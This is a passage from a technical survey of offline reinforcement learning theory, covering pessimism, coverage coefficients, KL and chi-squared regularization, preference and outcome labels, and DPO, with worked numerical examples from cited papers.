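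This is compatible with the failure of choosing the action with the best average, because the two results concern different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues fix the counts and let any action be the best, including the rarest, so pessimism can fail too. Rashidinejad and colleagues allow only problems where the data cover the best action well. In the problem with twenty rare actions, $n_{\min}=1$, so a bound of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ is too large to be useful.

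To see how differently the rules can behave, suppose a dataset has 10,000 records of a common treatment and 25 of a rare one, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The rare treatment's average then has a standard error of 0.2. The greedy learner compares the averages directly. One of the other two learners first subtracts two standard errors from each average, and the other first adds them.

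| Rare treatment's true advantage | Regret, pessimistic | Regret, greedy | Regret, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.168 | 0.032 | 0.0003 |
| −0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.032 | 0.168 |
| Worst case over all values | 0.21 | 0.034 | 0.21 |

All three worst cases halve when the number of records quadruples. The greedy rule has the smallest worst case because it treats the two possibilities equally.

With more actions, pessimism compares more favourably with optimism. The pessimistic rule needs only one good action with many records, whereas the optimistic rule needs many records of every action worse than some good one. Xiao and colleagues consider a dataset that covers a random $m$ of $k$ actions well and includes the others once each. Pessimism has the better regret bound unless the well-covered actions are the $m$ worst. With $k=10$ and $m=5$, that exception is one of 252 possible selections.

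They also prove that no rule can do nearly as well on every problem as the best rule for that problem among those with a near-optimal worst case. For any rule, there is a problem where its regret exceeds that of the best such rule by a factor that grows exponentially with $\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. The size of this factor is a poor guide to practical losses. With 400 records of each of two actions, the problems in the proof have a true gap of 1, and both regrets are below $10^{-40}$. The table is better evidence that the choice of rule matters, since its differences are large enough to notice.

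Xiao and colleagues justify pessimism by dividing the regret by the error in estimating the best action's value when we already know which action is best. In the table, that error is about 0.16 when the rare treatment is better and 0.008 when the common one is. The pessimistic learner's regret is never much more than the error, but the optimistic learner's regret of 0.168 is 21 times the error when the common treatment is better. Xiao and colleagues prove that pessimism keeps this ratio below a constant times $\sqrt{\ln n}$ on every problem with $n$ records, while the ratio for greedy and optimistic rules can grow faster. Pessimism is therefore preferable if we consider it less serious to miss the best action when its value is hard to estimate from the records.

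### When the best policy leaves the data

A guarantee that assumes the data fully cover the best policy does not apply if that policy leaves the data even occasionally. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with more cautious backups that, in certain settings, find approximately the best policy within the region the data cover. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) bounds the regret relative to the true optimum without assuming any coverage.

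They compare the real problem with an imaginary one, where any state-action pair without records gives no reward and leads to a state that never gives any. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty from each estimated Q-value. The regret bound has a constant part and a part that shrinks with the number of episodes $n$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $p_h$ is the probability that the best policy has left the data by step $h$, the constant part is

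$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}p_h,$$

which is the expected number of steps affected.

For the pairs that the data do cover, the main term is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}d_h^{\pi^\star}(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{s,a}(r_h+V^\star_{h+1})}{\mu_h(s,a)}}.$$

Here $d_h^{\pi^\star}$ and $\mu_h$ are the best policy's occupancy and the data distribution at step $h$. The variance is the variance of the reward plus the optimal value of the next state. In the two-day hospital example, drug B on the first day contributes 0.32 to the sum, drug A for improving patients contributes 0.38, and surgery for worsening patients contributes 0.69. The total is 1.39, so the term is 0.014 with 10,000 patients. Surgery accounts for about half of the total, although only one patient in five needs surgery.

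Now suppose the hospital had never operated on a worsening patient. The best policy would choose a treatment missing from the data for 20% of patients on the second day, so the bound would contain a constant of 0.2. The actual loss from giving those patients drug B instead is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04. The bound is larger because it allows for the case where the missing treatment always works and the recorded ones never do.

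Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If the records show only one of two treatments for a fraction $\xi$ of patients, the two-point method gives a lower bound of $\xi/4$ on the regret, while Yin and Wang's constant is at most $\xi$. They point out that earlier constants could exceed the largest possible regret. For example, the constant in Liu, Agarwal and colleagues' bound grows with the square of the horizon. With a horizon of 100 steps and a 2% chance of insufficient coverage, it is 200, but no policy can lose more than 100.

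### Penalizing distance from the data policy

Penalties based on counts are impractical for language models, which rarely see the same reply twice. Developers instead penalize the learned policy for moving away from the policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that produced the data. Usually they maximize

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each action's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by a factor proportional to $e^{\hat r(a)/\alpha}$. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action can become more than $e^{1/\alpha}$ times as likely as before. This does bound concentrability, but with $\alpha=0.1$ the limit is about 22,000.

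Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why this penalty is too weak. Let

$$\bar C(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right]$$

be the average ratio between the two policies, rather than the largest. If the reward model has root mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the data, it can misjudge the return of $\pi$ by up to $\sqrt{\bar C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon$. A policy that always takes an action with data probability 0.001 has $\bar C=1{,}000$, so the error can be $32\varepsilon$, and its KL divergence is 6.9. For an action with probability one in a million, the possible error is $1{,}000\varepsilon$, but the divergence only doubles to 13.8.

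Subtracting $\alpha\bar C(\pi)$ instead fixes the mismatch. This is the χ² penalty, since the χ² divergence equals $\bar C$ apart from a constant shift and scale. The argument uses the inequality

$$\sqrt{\bar C}\,\varepsilon\;\le\;\alpha\bar C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\alpha},$$

which holds for every $\alpha>0$. The penalty therefore covers any overestimate of the learner's own policy, except for the small remainder $\varepsilon^2/4\alpha$. Comparing the penalized values of $\hat\pi$ and any other policy $\pi$ then gives

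$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\bar C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon+\alpha\,\bar C(\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\alpha}.$$

The coverage of $\hat\pi$ no longer appears. With $\alpha=\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{\bar C(\pi)})$, the right side is $2\sqrt{\bar C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues prove a bound of this form for comparison data, where $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The best $\alpha$ depends on $\bar C(\pi)$, which the learner does not know in advance. Choosing $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ works for every $\pi$ at once, but the bound then grows linearly with $\bar C(\pi)$ instead of with its square root.

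They illustrate the difference with four actions. One makes up half of the data and has a reward of 1/2. Two rare ones have rewards of 1 and 0, and a common one has a reward of 0. With 1,000 comparisons and a probability of 0.0005 for each rare action, there is a 14% chance that neither rare action appears. A reward model that swaps the two then fits the data perfectly. The learner cannot hope to find the best action, but it should be able to match the familiar reward of 1/2. Solving both penalized problems with the swapped model gives these shortfalls from 1/2:

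| $\alpha$ | Shortfall with KL penalty | Shortfall with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.094 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.007 |

A strong penalty keeps too much probability on the common action, which has no reward. As $\alpha$ falls, the KL-penalized policy soon moves almost entirely to the wrong rare action, while the χ²-penalized policy gives that action less than 2% probability even at $\alpha=0.01$. A KL penalty with $\alpha$ near 0.15 is tolerable in this example, with a shortfall of 0.03, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which the KL penalty fails for every value of $\alpha$.

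The KL penalty is weaker still when errors in the learned reward can be huge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high learned reward with no more true utility than the base policy. Suppose the learned reward for an action is too high by a million, and the base policy takes that action once in $10^{12}$ replies. Raising its probability to 0.001 adds 1,000 to the average learned reward but only 0.02 to the KL divergence. The other 99.9% of replies keep their old proportions, so true utility hardly changes. The same shift raises $\bar C$ by a million. Kwa and colleagues also find that with light-tailed errors, weakening the KL penalty can raise true utility without limit, and the reward models they measured looked light-tailed.

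### Regret on the regularized objective

Several recent papers prove much faster rates for KL-regularized bandits, but they measure regret in the penalized objective $J_\alpha(\pi)=J(\pi)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, relative to the policy that maximizes it. In the untried-arm example, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never takes arm 2, so taking it would incur an infinite penalty. Arm 1 is then optimal in both problems, and a learner that picks arm 1 has no regularized regret, but its ordinary regret is still 1/2 if arm 2 has reward 1.

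Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, show that a regularized regret of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ records when the data cover the best regularized policy. For ordinary regret the order is $1/\varepsilon^2$. The objective is curved around its maximum, so a small departure from the best policy costs only about its square. If the learner's reward estimates are never too high, its regularized regret is at most

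$$\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\pi^\star_\alpha}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big],$$

where $\pi^\star_\alpha$ is the best regularized policy. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a root mean squared error of 0.02 under that policy, this is 0.004. Without pessimism, the average would be over a policy somewhere between the learner's and the best one, and the data might not cover it. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to $C^\star$, so the dependence on coverage is real.

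Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settle the rate up to logarithms. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $n$ records, the worst-case regularized regret is of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{SAC^\star}{\alpha n},\ \sqrt{\frac{SAC^\star}{n}}\right\},$$

where $C^\star$ refers to the best regularized policy. For one state, ten actions, $C^\star=4$ and 40,000 records, this gives 0.01 at $\alpha=0.1$. Once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.03, the second term takes over and the rate stays at 0.03.

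The factor $A$, which is absent from the bounds for ordinary regret, does not mean that regularization makes the same data less useful. Suppose 30 actions are equally common and ten are tied for best. An ordinary optimal policy that picks one of the ten has $C^\star=30$. Even a very weak KL penalty favours spreading probability over all ten, which gives $C^\star=3$. Ji and colleagues build their lower bound for weak regularization from problems with such ties, where the smaller coefficient does not reflect how rare each good action is.

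The fast rate does not require pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reaches $1/\varepsilon$ with plain estimates, but Ji and colleagues note that its bound contains a factor of $e^{1/\alpha}$. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) uses pessimism to prove the same rate for forward-KL regularization, which reverses the order of the two policies in the divergence. For χ² regularization, Zhao and colleagues need neither pessimism nor any coverage condition, because the penalty keeps both the learner's policy and the best regularized one close to the data.

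These results give weaker guarantees for ordinary regret. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J_\alpha(\pi^\star_\alpha)-J_\alpha(\hat\pi)\big]+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If $\pi$ always takes an action with data probability $1/C$, the last term is $\alpha\ln C$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $C=4$, it is 0.14, and more data does not reduce it. To bring this bound on ordinary regret down to $\varepsilon$, the learner must shrink $\alpha$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and it again needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ records. With a χ² penalty, the last term becomes $\alpha(C-1)/2$, so the coverage coefficient, which is absent from the regularized bound, appears in this one.

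### Stopping early

Another way to stay near the data is to stop optimizing before the learned reward reaches its maximum. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this could help by optimizing a proxy reward instead of the true one in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell as optimization continued.

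Karwowski and colleagues give a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true return, but it needs a known limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A policy's return is the sum of its occupancies times the rewards, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of occupancies along which return rises fastest. If the true reward's direction is within 30° of the proxy's, any change of policy within 60° of the proxy's direction cannot lower the true return. The learner can continue until the constraints on possible policies force it to move at more than 60° from the proxy's direction.

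A low average error on the data does not guarantee such a limit. In the earlier two-action example, the squared error was only 0.001, but the reward model ranked the actions in the wrong order. With two actions, a policy can change only by moving probability from one to the other, so the directions that increase the true and learned rewards are 180° apart. Every step that raises the learned reward therefore lowers the true reward, so no amount of optimization against the learned reward is safe.

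## Learning rewards from preferences and outcome labels

So far we have assumed that the data include a reward for every action, but many datasets don't. Language model developers mostly ask people which of two replies they prefer, and a hospital may record only whether a patient had recovered by the end of the stay. The learner must then infer the rewards, which can change how well the data must cover good policies.

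### What a comparison reveals

The usual assumption about such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If two replies have rewards $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, people prefer $a$ with probability

$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A reply with reward 0.9 beats one with reward 0.6 in 57% of comparisons. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change this percentage, so comparisons determine only differences between rewards. If people only compare replies to the same prompt, each prompt has its own unknown constant. A pessimistic learner must therefore evaluate how much better a policy is than some reference, instead of the policy's worst-case return.

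The comparisons also have to link the actions. If people compare A only with B, and C only with D, we can't learn whether C is better than A, however much data we collect. Zhu and colleagues draw an edge between each pair of compared actions and require the resulting graph to be connected. The graph is always connected when the two actions in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

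A comparison is most informative when the rewards are close. The slope of the logistic function $\sigma$ is 1/4 at a gap of zero but only 0.000045 at a gap of 10, where the better reply wins almost every time and the result gives little information about the size of the gap. Let $\kappa$ be one over the slope at the largest possible gap. It is about 5 if that gap is 1 and 22,000 if it is 10, and it multiplies most error bounds for preference data.

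### Accurate differences and a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues study rewards of the form $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$ with known features. The learner estimates $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the data, where $x$ is the difference between the two feature vectors in a comparison. With probability $1-\delta$, the estimate from $n$ comparisons satisfies

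$$(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta)\;\le\;c\,\kappa^2\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

for some constant $c$. The left side is the mean squared error of the predicted reward differences on the compared pairs, and it shrinks without any assumption about coverage.

Even so, Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four actions, the policy that maximizes the estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. Maximizing the estimated reward fails for the same kind of reason in a simpler problem with three actions, A, B and C. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between A and B, and one is between B and C.

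| Action | True reward | Learned reward if C wins its comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0 | −1 |
| C | −0.5 | 1 |

C wins its only comparison with probability 0.38. When it does, maximum likelihood puts C as far above B as the limits allow, while the many comparisons of A with B keep A about 0.5 above B. With 10,000 comparisons the mean squared error is only 0.0006, but the learner picks C and has a regret of 1. More comparisons of A with B do not help, so the expected regret stays near 0.38.

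A pessimistic learner keeps every reward function that is reasonably consistent with the data, and values each action by its worst-case advantage over a reference action, here B. C would beat B with probability 0.88 if its reward were 2 higher, and with probability 0.5 if their rewards were equal. One win cannot rule out equal rewards, so C's worst-case advantage is at most zero. A's worst-case advantage is close to 0.5, so the learner picks A.

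In general, let $\bar\phi$ be the best policy's average feature vector and $v$ the reference's. The pessimistic policy has regret of at most order

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\sqrt{(\bar\phi-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar\phi-v)} .$$

The second square root measures coverage and is about 1 in the example, because nearly all comparisons are between the best action and the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. They also prove a lower bound of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ for problems where a coverage measure of this kind is at most $\Lambda$, so the dependence on coverage is unavoidable.

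Some developers ask people to rank several replies at once and then split each ranking into pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the reward to these pairs also gives a consistent estimate, though with many rankings, maximizing the likelihood of the whole rankings gives an estimate with smaller variance.

### Comparing whole trajectories

When people compare complete courses of treatment, the learner must also infer which steps earned the reward. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows the reward $r(\tau)$ to be any function of the whole trajectory $\tau$, as long as it belongs to a known class. Each record pairs a trajectory from a distribution $\mu_0$ with an independent one from $\mu_1$ and shows which one a person preferred.

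Their method first finds the reward function with the highest likelihood. It then keeps every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the highest. Finally, it picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, where the worst case is over the functions it kept. This last step is computationally hard in general, so they also suggest a version that turns the likelihood condition into a penalty and alternates between updating the policy to raise the advantage and updating the reward function to lower it.

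The guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient made for comparisons. For a candidate reward $r$, let $e_r(\tau)$ be the true reward of $\tau$ minus $r(\tau)$. The coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the largest value over the class of

$$\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi}[e_r]-\mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[e_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_1}\big[(e_r(\tau^0)-e_r(\tau^1))^2\big]}},$$

or zero if that is larger. The numerator is the amount by which $r$ understates the advantage of $\pi$ over the reference, and the denominator is the typical error on the compared pairs. Write $C_r$ for this coefficient and $N$ for the number of comparisons. If the learner knows the transitions, it falls short of $\pi$ by at most order $C_r\,\kappa\sqrt{\ln(|\mathcal G|/\delta)/N}$, where $|\mathcal G|$ is the effective size of the reward class. Unknown transitions add a second term that needs only state-action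 coverage.

If the reference is a policy's own trajectory distribution, the numerator for that policy is zero. The learned policy is then at least as good as the reference with high probability, even if the data cover no other policy.

With the reference set to $\mu_1$, $C_r$ is at most the square root of the trajectory coefficient, which is the largest ratio between the probability of a trajectory under $\pi$ and under $\mu_0$. The trajectory coefficient can be much larger than the state-action coefficient used so far. If doctors choose between two treatments by a coin toss for 20 days, each choice has probability 1/2, but each complete sequence has a probability of about one in a million. In a problem with one state per day, the state-action coefficient is then at most 2, while the trajectory coefficient of a policy that follows a fixed sequence is $2^{20}$. A small reward class may keep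 $C_r$ well below the square root of the trajectory coefficient.

### Two recorded sequences that hide the answer

Zhan and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is not enough in their setting, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. Their construction can be pictured as two versions of a two-day hospital stay in which the patient's recorded state never changes. In the first, drug $x$ gives a reward of 1 each day and drug $y$ gives 0, and in the second these rewards are swapped.

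| Treatments | Share of records | Total reward if $x$ works | Total reward if $y$ works |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, then $y$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $y$, then $x$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $x$ on both days | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $y$ on both days | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every recorded stay has a total reward of 1 in both problems, so every comparison is a fair coin toss. Any policy's regrets in the two problems add up to 2. By the two-point method, every learner therefore has an expected regret of at least 1 in one of them, however many comparisons it receives. Each drug appears in half of the records on each day, so the state-action coefficient is only 2.

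The trajectory coefficient is infinite because the data contain neither of the best sequences. For a state-action coefficient $C$ between 1 and 2, Zhan and colleagues make the problem hard for only a fraction of patients, and the regret falls to order $C-1$.

They add another lower bound, of order $\sqrt{(C-1)/N}$ when there are many comparisons, where $C$ now bounds the trajectory coefficient. The proof uses a version of the rare-arm problem whose arms are whole sequences. In this problem, the state-action and trajectory coefficients are equal for $C\ge2$, so it does not show which of the two matters, and the argument against state-action coverage depends on the two-day example.

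### When state-action coverage is enough

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reach the opposite conclusion for rewards that add up over steps. In their main setting, each record contains a complete trajectory and one label between 0 and $H$, whose average is the trajectory's total reward. They prove that a regret of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of

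$$\frac{H^4\,C^\star}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories, up to logarithms, where $C^\star$ is the largest state-action ratio at any step. The guarantee assumes that the learner has a class containing the true step-by-step rewards and a class of value functions that is complete for every candidate reward.

The algorithm fits the step rewards and a value function together to match the labels and satisfy the one-step backup, favoring pairs that give the current policy the lowest value relative to the recorded actions. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values and repeats. The final policy picks one of the policies from these rounds at random for each episode.

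State-action coverage is enough because of an inequality about sums. Let $g(s,a)$ be the error in the learned reward for one step. If a Markov policy, which chooses actions from the current state alone, collected the data, then

$$\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2\;\le\;H\,C^{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The right side contains the squared error in the predicted total reward, which the learner can measure using the labels. If the predicted total is accurate on the data, the predicted return is therefore accurate for any covered policy, even if the learner assigns the reward to the wrong steps. The factor is $HC^\pi$ rather than the trajectory coefficient, which can be exponential in $H$.

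Ren and Xie trace the inequality to a 2025 paper by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, and use an improved version from later work. By their account, the 2025 paper showed that a learner can turn labels for whole trajectories into substitute rewards for single steps, with a statistical penalty that depends on state-action coverage. Outcome labels can then match step-by-step labels up to a polynomial factor in the horizon. Experiments had found an advantage for step-by-step labels on hard mathematics problems. The result suggests that the algorithms, rather than the information in the labels, may be responsible for some of that advantage.

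### How the two results fit together

Zhan and colleagues' example and Ren and Xie's theorem both concern rewards that add up over steps, and both compare the learner with the best policy. The type of label does not explain the difference between the two results either, because every total in the two-day example is 1, so seeing the totals would not help the learner.

The difference is in how the trajectories arise. In the two-day example, the doctors always switch drugs from one day to the next, but the recorded state does not include the previous day's drug, so no Markov policy behaves this way. Let $g$ be the difference between the two possible reward functions, which is 1 for $x$ and −1 for $y$. It sums to zero over every recorded stay but to 2 under the policy that always gives $x$, so the inequality fails.

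Under a Markov policy that gave each drug half the time, some stays would have the same drug on both days. The data would then include totals of 2 and 0, and we could soon tell which drug works. Adding the previous drug to the state would make the doctors' policy Markov, but no record would contain $x$ after $x$. The state-action coefficient would then be infinite, and the theorem would no longer give any guarantee.

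In text generation, the state is the whole text so far, so every policy is Markov. But the last state and action determine the entire reply, so the state-action coefficient equals the trajectory coefficient. Ren and Xie's theorem therefore still requires data that cover complete replies, or at least a class of reward functions that limits the possible errors.

### The price of one label per trajectory

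Ren and Xie also prove that the factor $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ is unavoidable, using a chain with one state per step and two actions. At each step, one action has a mean reward of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other $(1-\Delta)/2$. The data policy chooses each action with probability $1/2$, and the label is either $H$ or 0, with the correct average.

Guessing every action gives an average regret of $H\Delta/2$, so a regret of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to $\Delta=2\varepsilon/H$. Changing one action shifts the probability of the label $H$ by $\Delta/H$, or $2\varepsilon/H^2$. Detecting a shift of this size takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

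With $H=10$ and $\Delta=0.2$, the best policy has return 6 and guessing has return 5. The table shows how many trajectories a learner needs to identify, with 95% probability, which of the two actions at a step is better by comparing their average labels.

| What each record shows | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|
| A reward of 0 or 1 at every step | 70 |
| Only the sum of those ten rewards | 680 |
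| One label, either 0 or 10 | 6,800 |

Observing only the sum of the step rewards multiplies the number of trajectories needed by $H$, because noise from the other steps obscures the effect of one action. The all-or-nothing label is noisier still and multiplies the number by $H$ again. Ren and Xie put the overall increase at one factor of $H$, because problems with harder transitions can take $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories even when the data show every reward.

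Replacing labels with comparisons keeps the dependence on $C^\star$ but can be much more expensive. Suppose people choose according to $\sigma$ of $\beta$ times the difference in total reward. Ren and Xie's bound on the number of trajectories then grows by a factor of about

$$1+\frac{2}{\beta^2}\big(2+e^{\beta H}+e^{-\beta H}\big).$$

For $H=10$ and $\beta=1$, this factor is about 44,000. They treat $\beta$ and $H$ as fixed and call the factor a constant of the preference model, but it grows exponentially with the horizon. Even if $\beta$ takes the most favourable value for each horizon, about $2.4/H$, the factor grows as $H^2$ and the whole bound as $H^6$. No matching lower bound shows that learning from comparisons requires a factor this large.

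### When every step has to succeed

Many outcomes are not sums. A proof is correct only if every step is correct, and an operation may fail because of one mistake. Ren and Xie model this with a reward of 1 if all $H$ steps succeed and 0 otherwise. They prove that for such rewards every learner has a worst-case regret of at least

$$\frac14\Big(1-\frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\Big)$$

with $n$ trajectories, even when transitions are deterministic and the state-action coefficient is at most 2. For 20 steps, a regret below 1/8 takes at least 262,144 trajectories.

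The problem resembles the earlier combination lock, here a chain with two actions per step, except that the data don't identify which step caused a failure. If the data policy picks each action uniformly at random, each failure rules out only one of about a million possible sequences. If each step were labeled as a success or failure, a single trajectory would be enough to find the correct sequence, so learning from step-by-step labels takes exponentially fewer trajectories here.

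The difficulty depends on how often the recorded trajectories succeed. If the data policy picks the correct action 90% of the time, 12% of its trajectories succeed. A dataset of 24 trajectories then has a 95% chance of containing at least one success, which the learner can copy. The state-action coefficient falls only from 2 to 1.1, while the trajectory coefficient falls from about a million to 8. Trajectory coverage is therefore the better guide to difficulty when the outcome isn't a sum of per-step rewards.

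| Data | Reward | State-action coverage enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov policy | Sum over steps | Yes |
| Any distribution over trajectories | Sum over steps | No |
| Markov policy | All steps must succeed | No |

Ren and Xie give a positive result for outcomes that combine the step rewards in a sufficiently regular way. One condition is that a difference in step rewards must cause a noticeable difference in outcomes on the data. They measure this by the largest ratio of the summed squared differences in step rewards to the squared difference in outcomes. This ratio is at least 10 million for the 20-step chain with coin tosses. It can exaggerate the difficulty, however. When the outcome is an ordinary sum, the ratio is infinite if the class contains two reward functions that differ only by moving a constant from one step to another, even though this changes no policy's return.

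Comparing individual actions avoids having to assign credit to steps. Zhan and colleagues consider people who choose between two actions in the same state according to $Q^\star$, so their judgement includes the later consequences. The learner estimates the differences in $Q^\star$ and picks the best action in each state. This works without pessimism if few states have nearly tied actions, the data cover the states that the best policy visits, and one of the two compared actions ranges over all the alternatives. Differences in $Q^\star$ can be much smaller than total rewards, which keeps $\kappa$ small. But the method needs people who can judge what the best continuation from each action is worth.

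### Direct preference optimization

Developers often skip the reward model altogether. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons directly, as Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. It starts from the KL-regularized objective, whose best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)e^{r(a)/\alpha}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(a)=\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$ plus a constant, and the constant cancels in a comparison. DPO therefore minimizes

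$$-\ln\sigma\left(\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+)}-\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-)}\right),$$

averaged over the data, where $a^+$ is the preferred reply and $a^-$ the other one.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the replies that people compared. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives replies A and B a probability of 49.5% each and reply C 1%, but the data compare only A with B. If A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's and $\alpha=0.5$, the loss is lowest when A is $e\approx2.7$ times as likely as B. Any policy with this ratio has the same loss, whether it never produces C or produces it 99% of the time.

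A learner that fits a reward model and then optimizes the regularized objective is better protected. The comparisons provide no information about C's reward, but if the model's rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the worst case for this problem is 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Even then, the regularized policy gives C a probability of only 3.9%. The optimization stage applies the KL penalty to every reply the policy can produce, including those missing from the data, and needs no new human labels.

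With bounded rewards, a reward model therefore has to be accurate only for policies that the penalty keeps near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO needs either comparisons that cover every reply on which its policy class could place a large probability, or a policy class that ties the probabilities of different replies together. This difference depends on the limit on rewards, because a reward model that could give C a reward of 1,000 would lead to the same bad policy as DPO. A DPO learner restricted to policies with $\alpha\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in a fixed range would have similar protection, though it would have to enforce that range for replies missing from the data as well.

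### Learning from a fixed source of comparisons

Even when the data come from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself, good replies may be so rare that any method needs a great many comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove this for one prompt with $d$ possible replies and $n$ comparisons between independent draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The learner must estimate the best regularized policy $\pi^\star$, which is nearly uniform in the hard problems.

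Both policies have the form $\pi(a)\propto e^{\theta_a}$. The adversary may choose a reference policy whose parameters differ from those of $\pi^\star$ by at most $R$, adding up the absolute differences. For every learner, the worst-case errors are then at least of order

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_1\;\gtrsim\;d\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},\qquad \mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\hat\pi)\;\gtrsim\;\min\Big\{\frac Cn,\ \frac1{d^2}\Big\}.$$

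The coefficient $C$ compares how much the replies' features vary under $\pi^\star$ and under the least favourable policy within distance $R$. Kim and colleagues say it is of order $e^R$ in these problems. The number of replies appears in the parameter error but not in the main term for the divergence.

With ten replies and $R=5$, the reference policy can give one reply a probability of 94% and each of the others 0.64%. About 89% of comparisons then pair the common reply with itself and carry no information. Out of 10,000 comparisons, about 126 pair a given rare reply with a different reply, compared with 1,800 under a uniform policy.

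If the limit $R$ applies to the Euclidean distance instead, the parameter error in that distance is at least of order $\sqrt{dC/n}$. $C$ is then of order $e^{\sqrt2R}/d$, so the number of replies cancels out of the bound. In this case, the worst reference policy makes only one reply extremely rare, so the learner has one difficult reward to estimate.

These bounds are on a KL divergence, not ordinary regret. The regret on the regularized objective is $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^\star)$, which reverses the order of the two policies, though the two divergences are nearly equal when the policies are close. Since $\theta$ contains $r/\alpha$, $R$ can be larger when the penalty is weaker. If rewards differ by 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, $R$ can be 10 and $C$ about 22,000.

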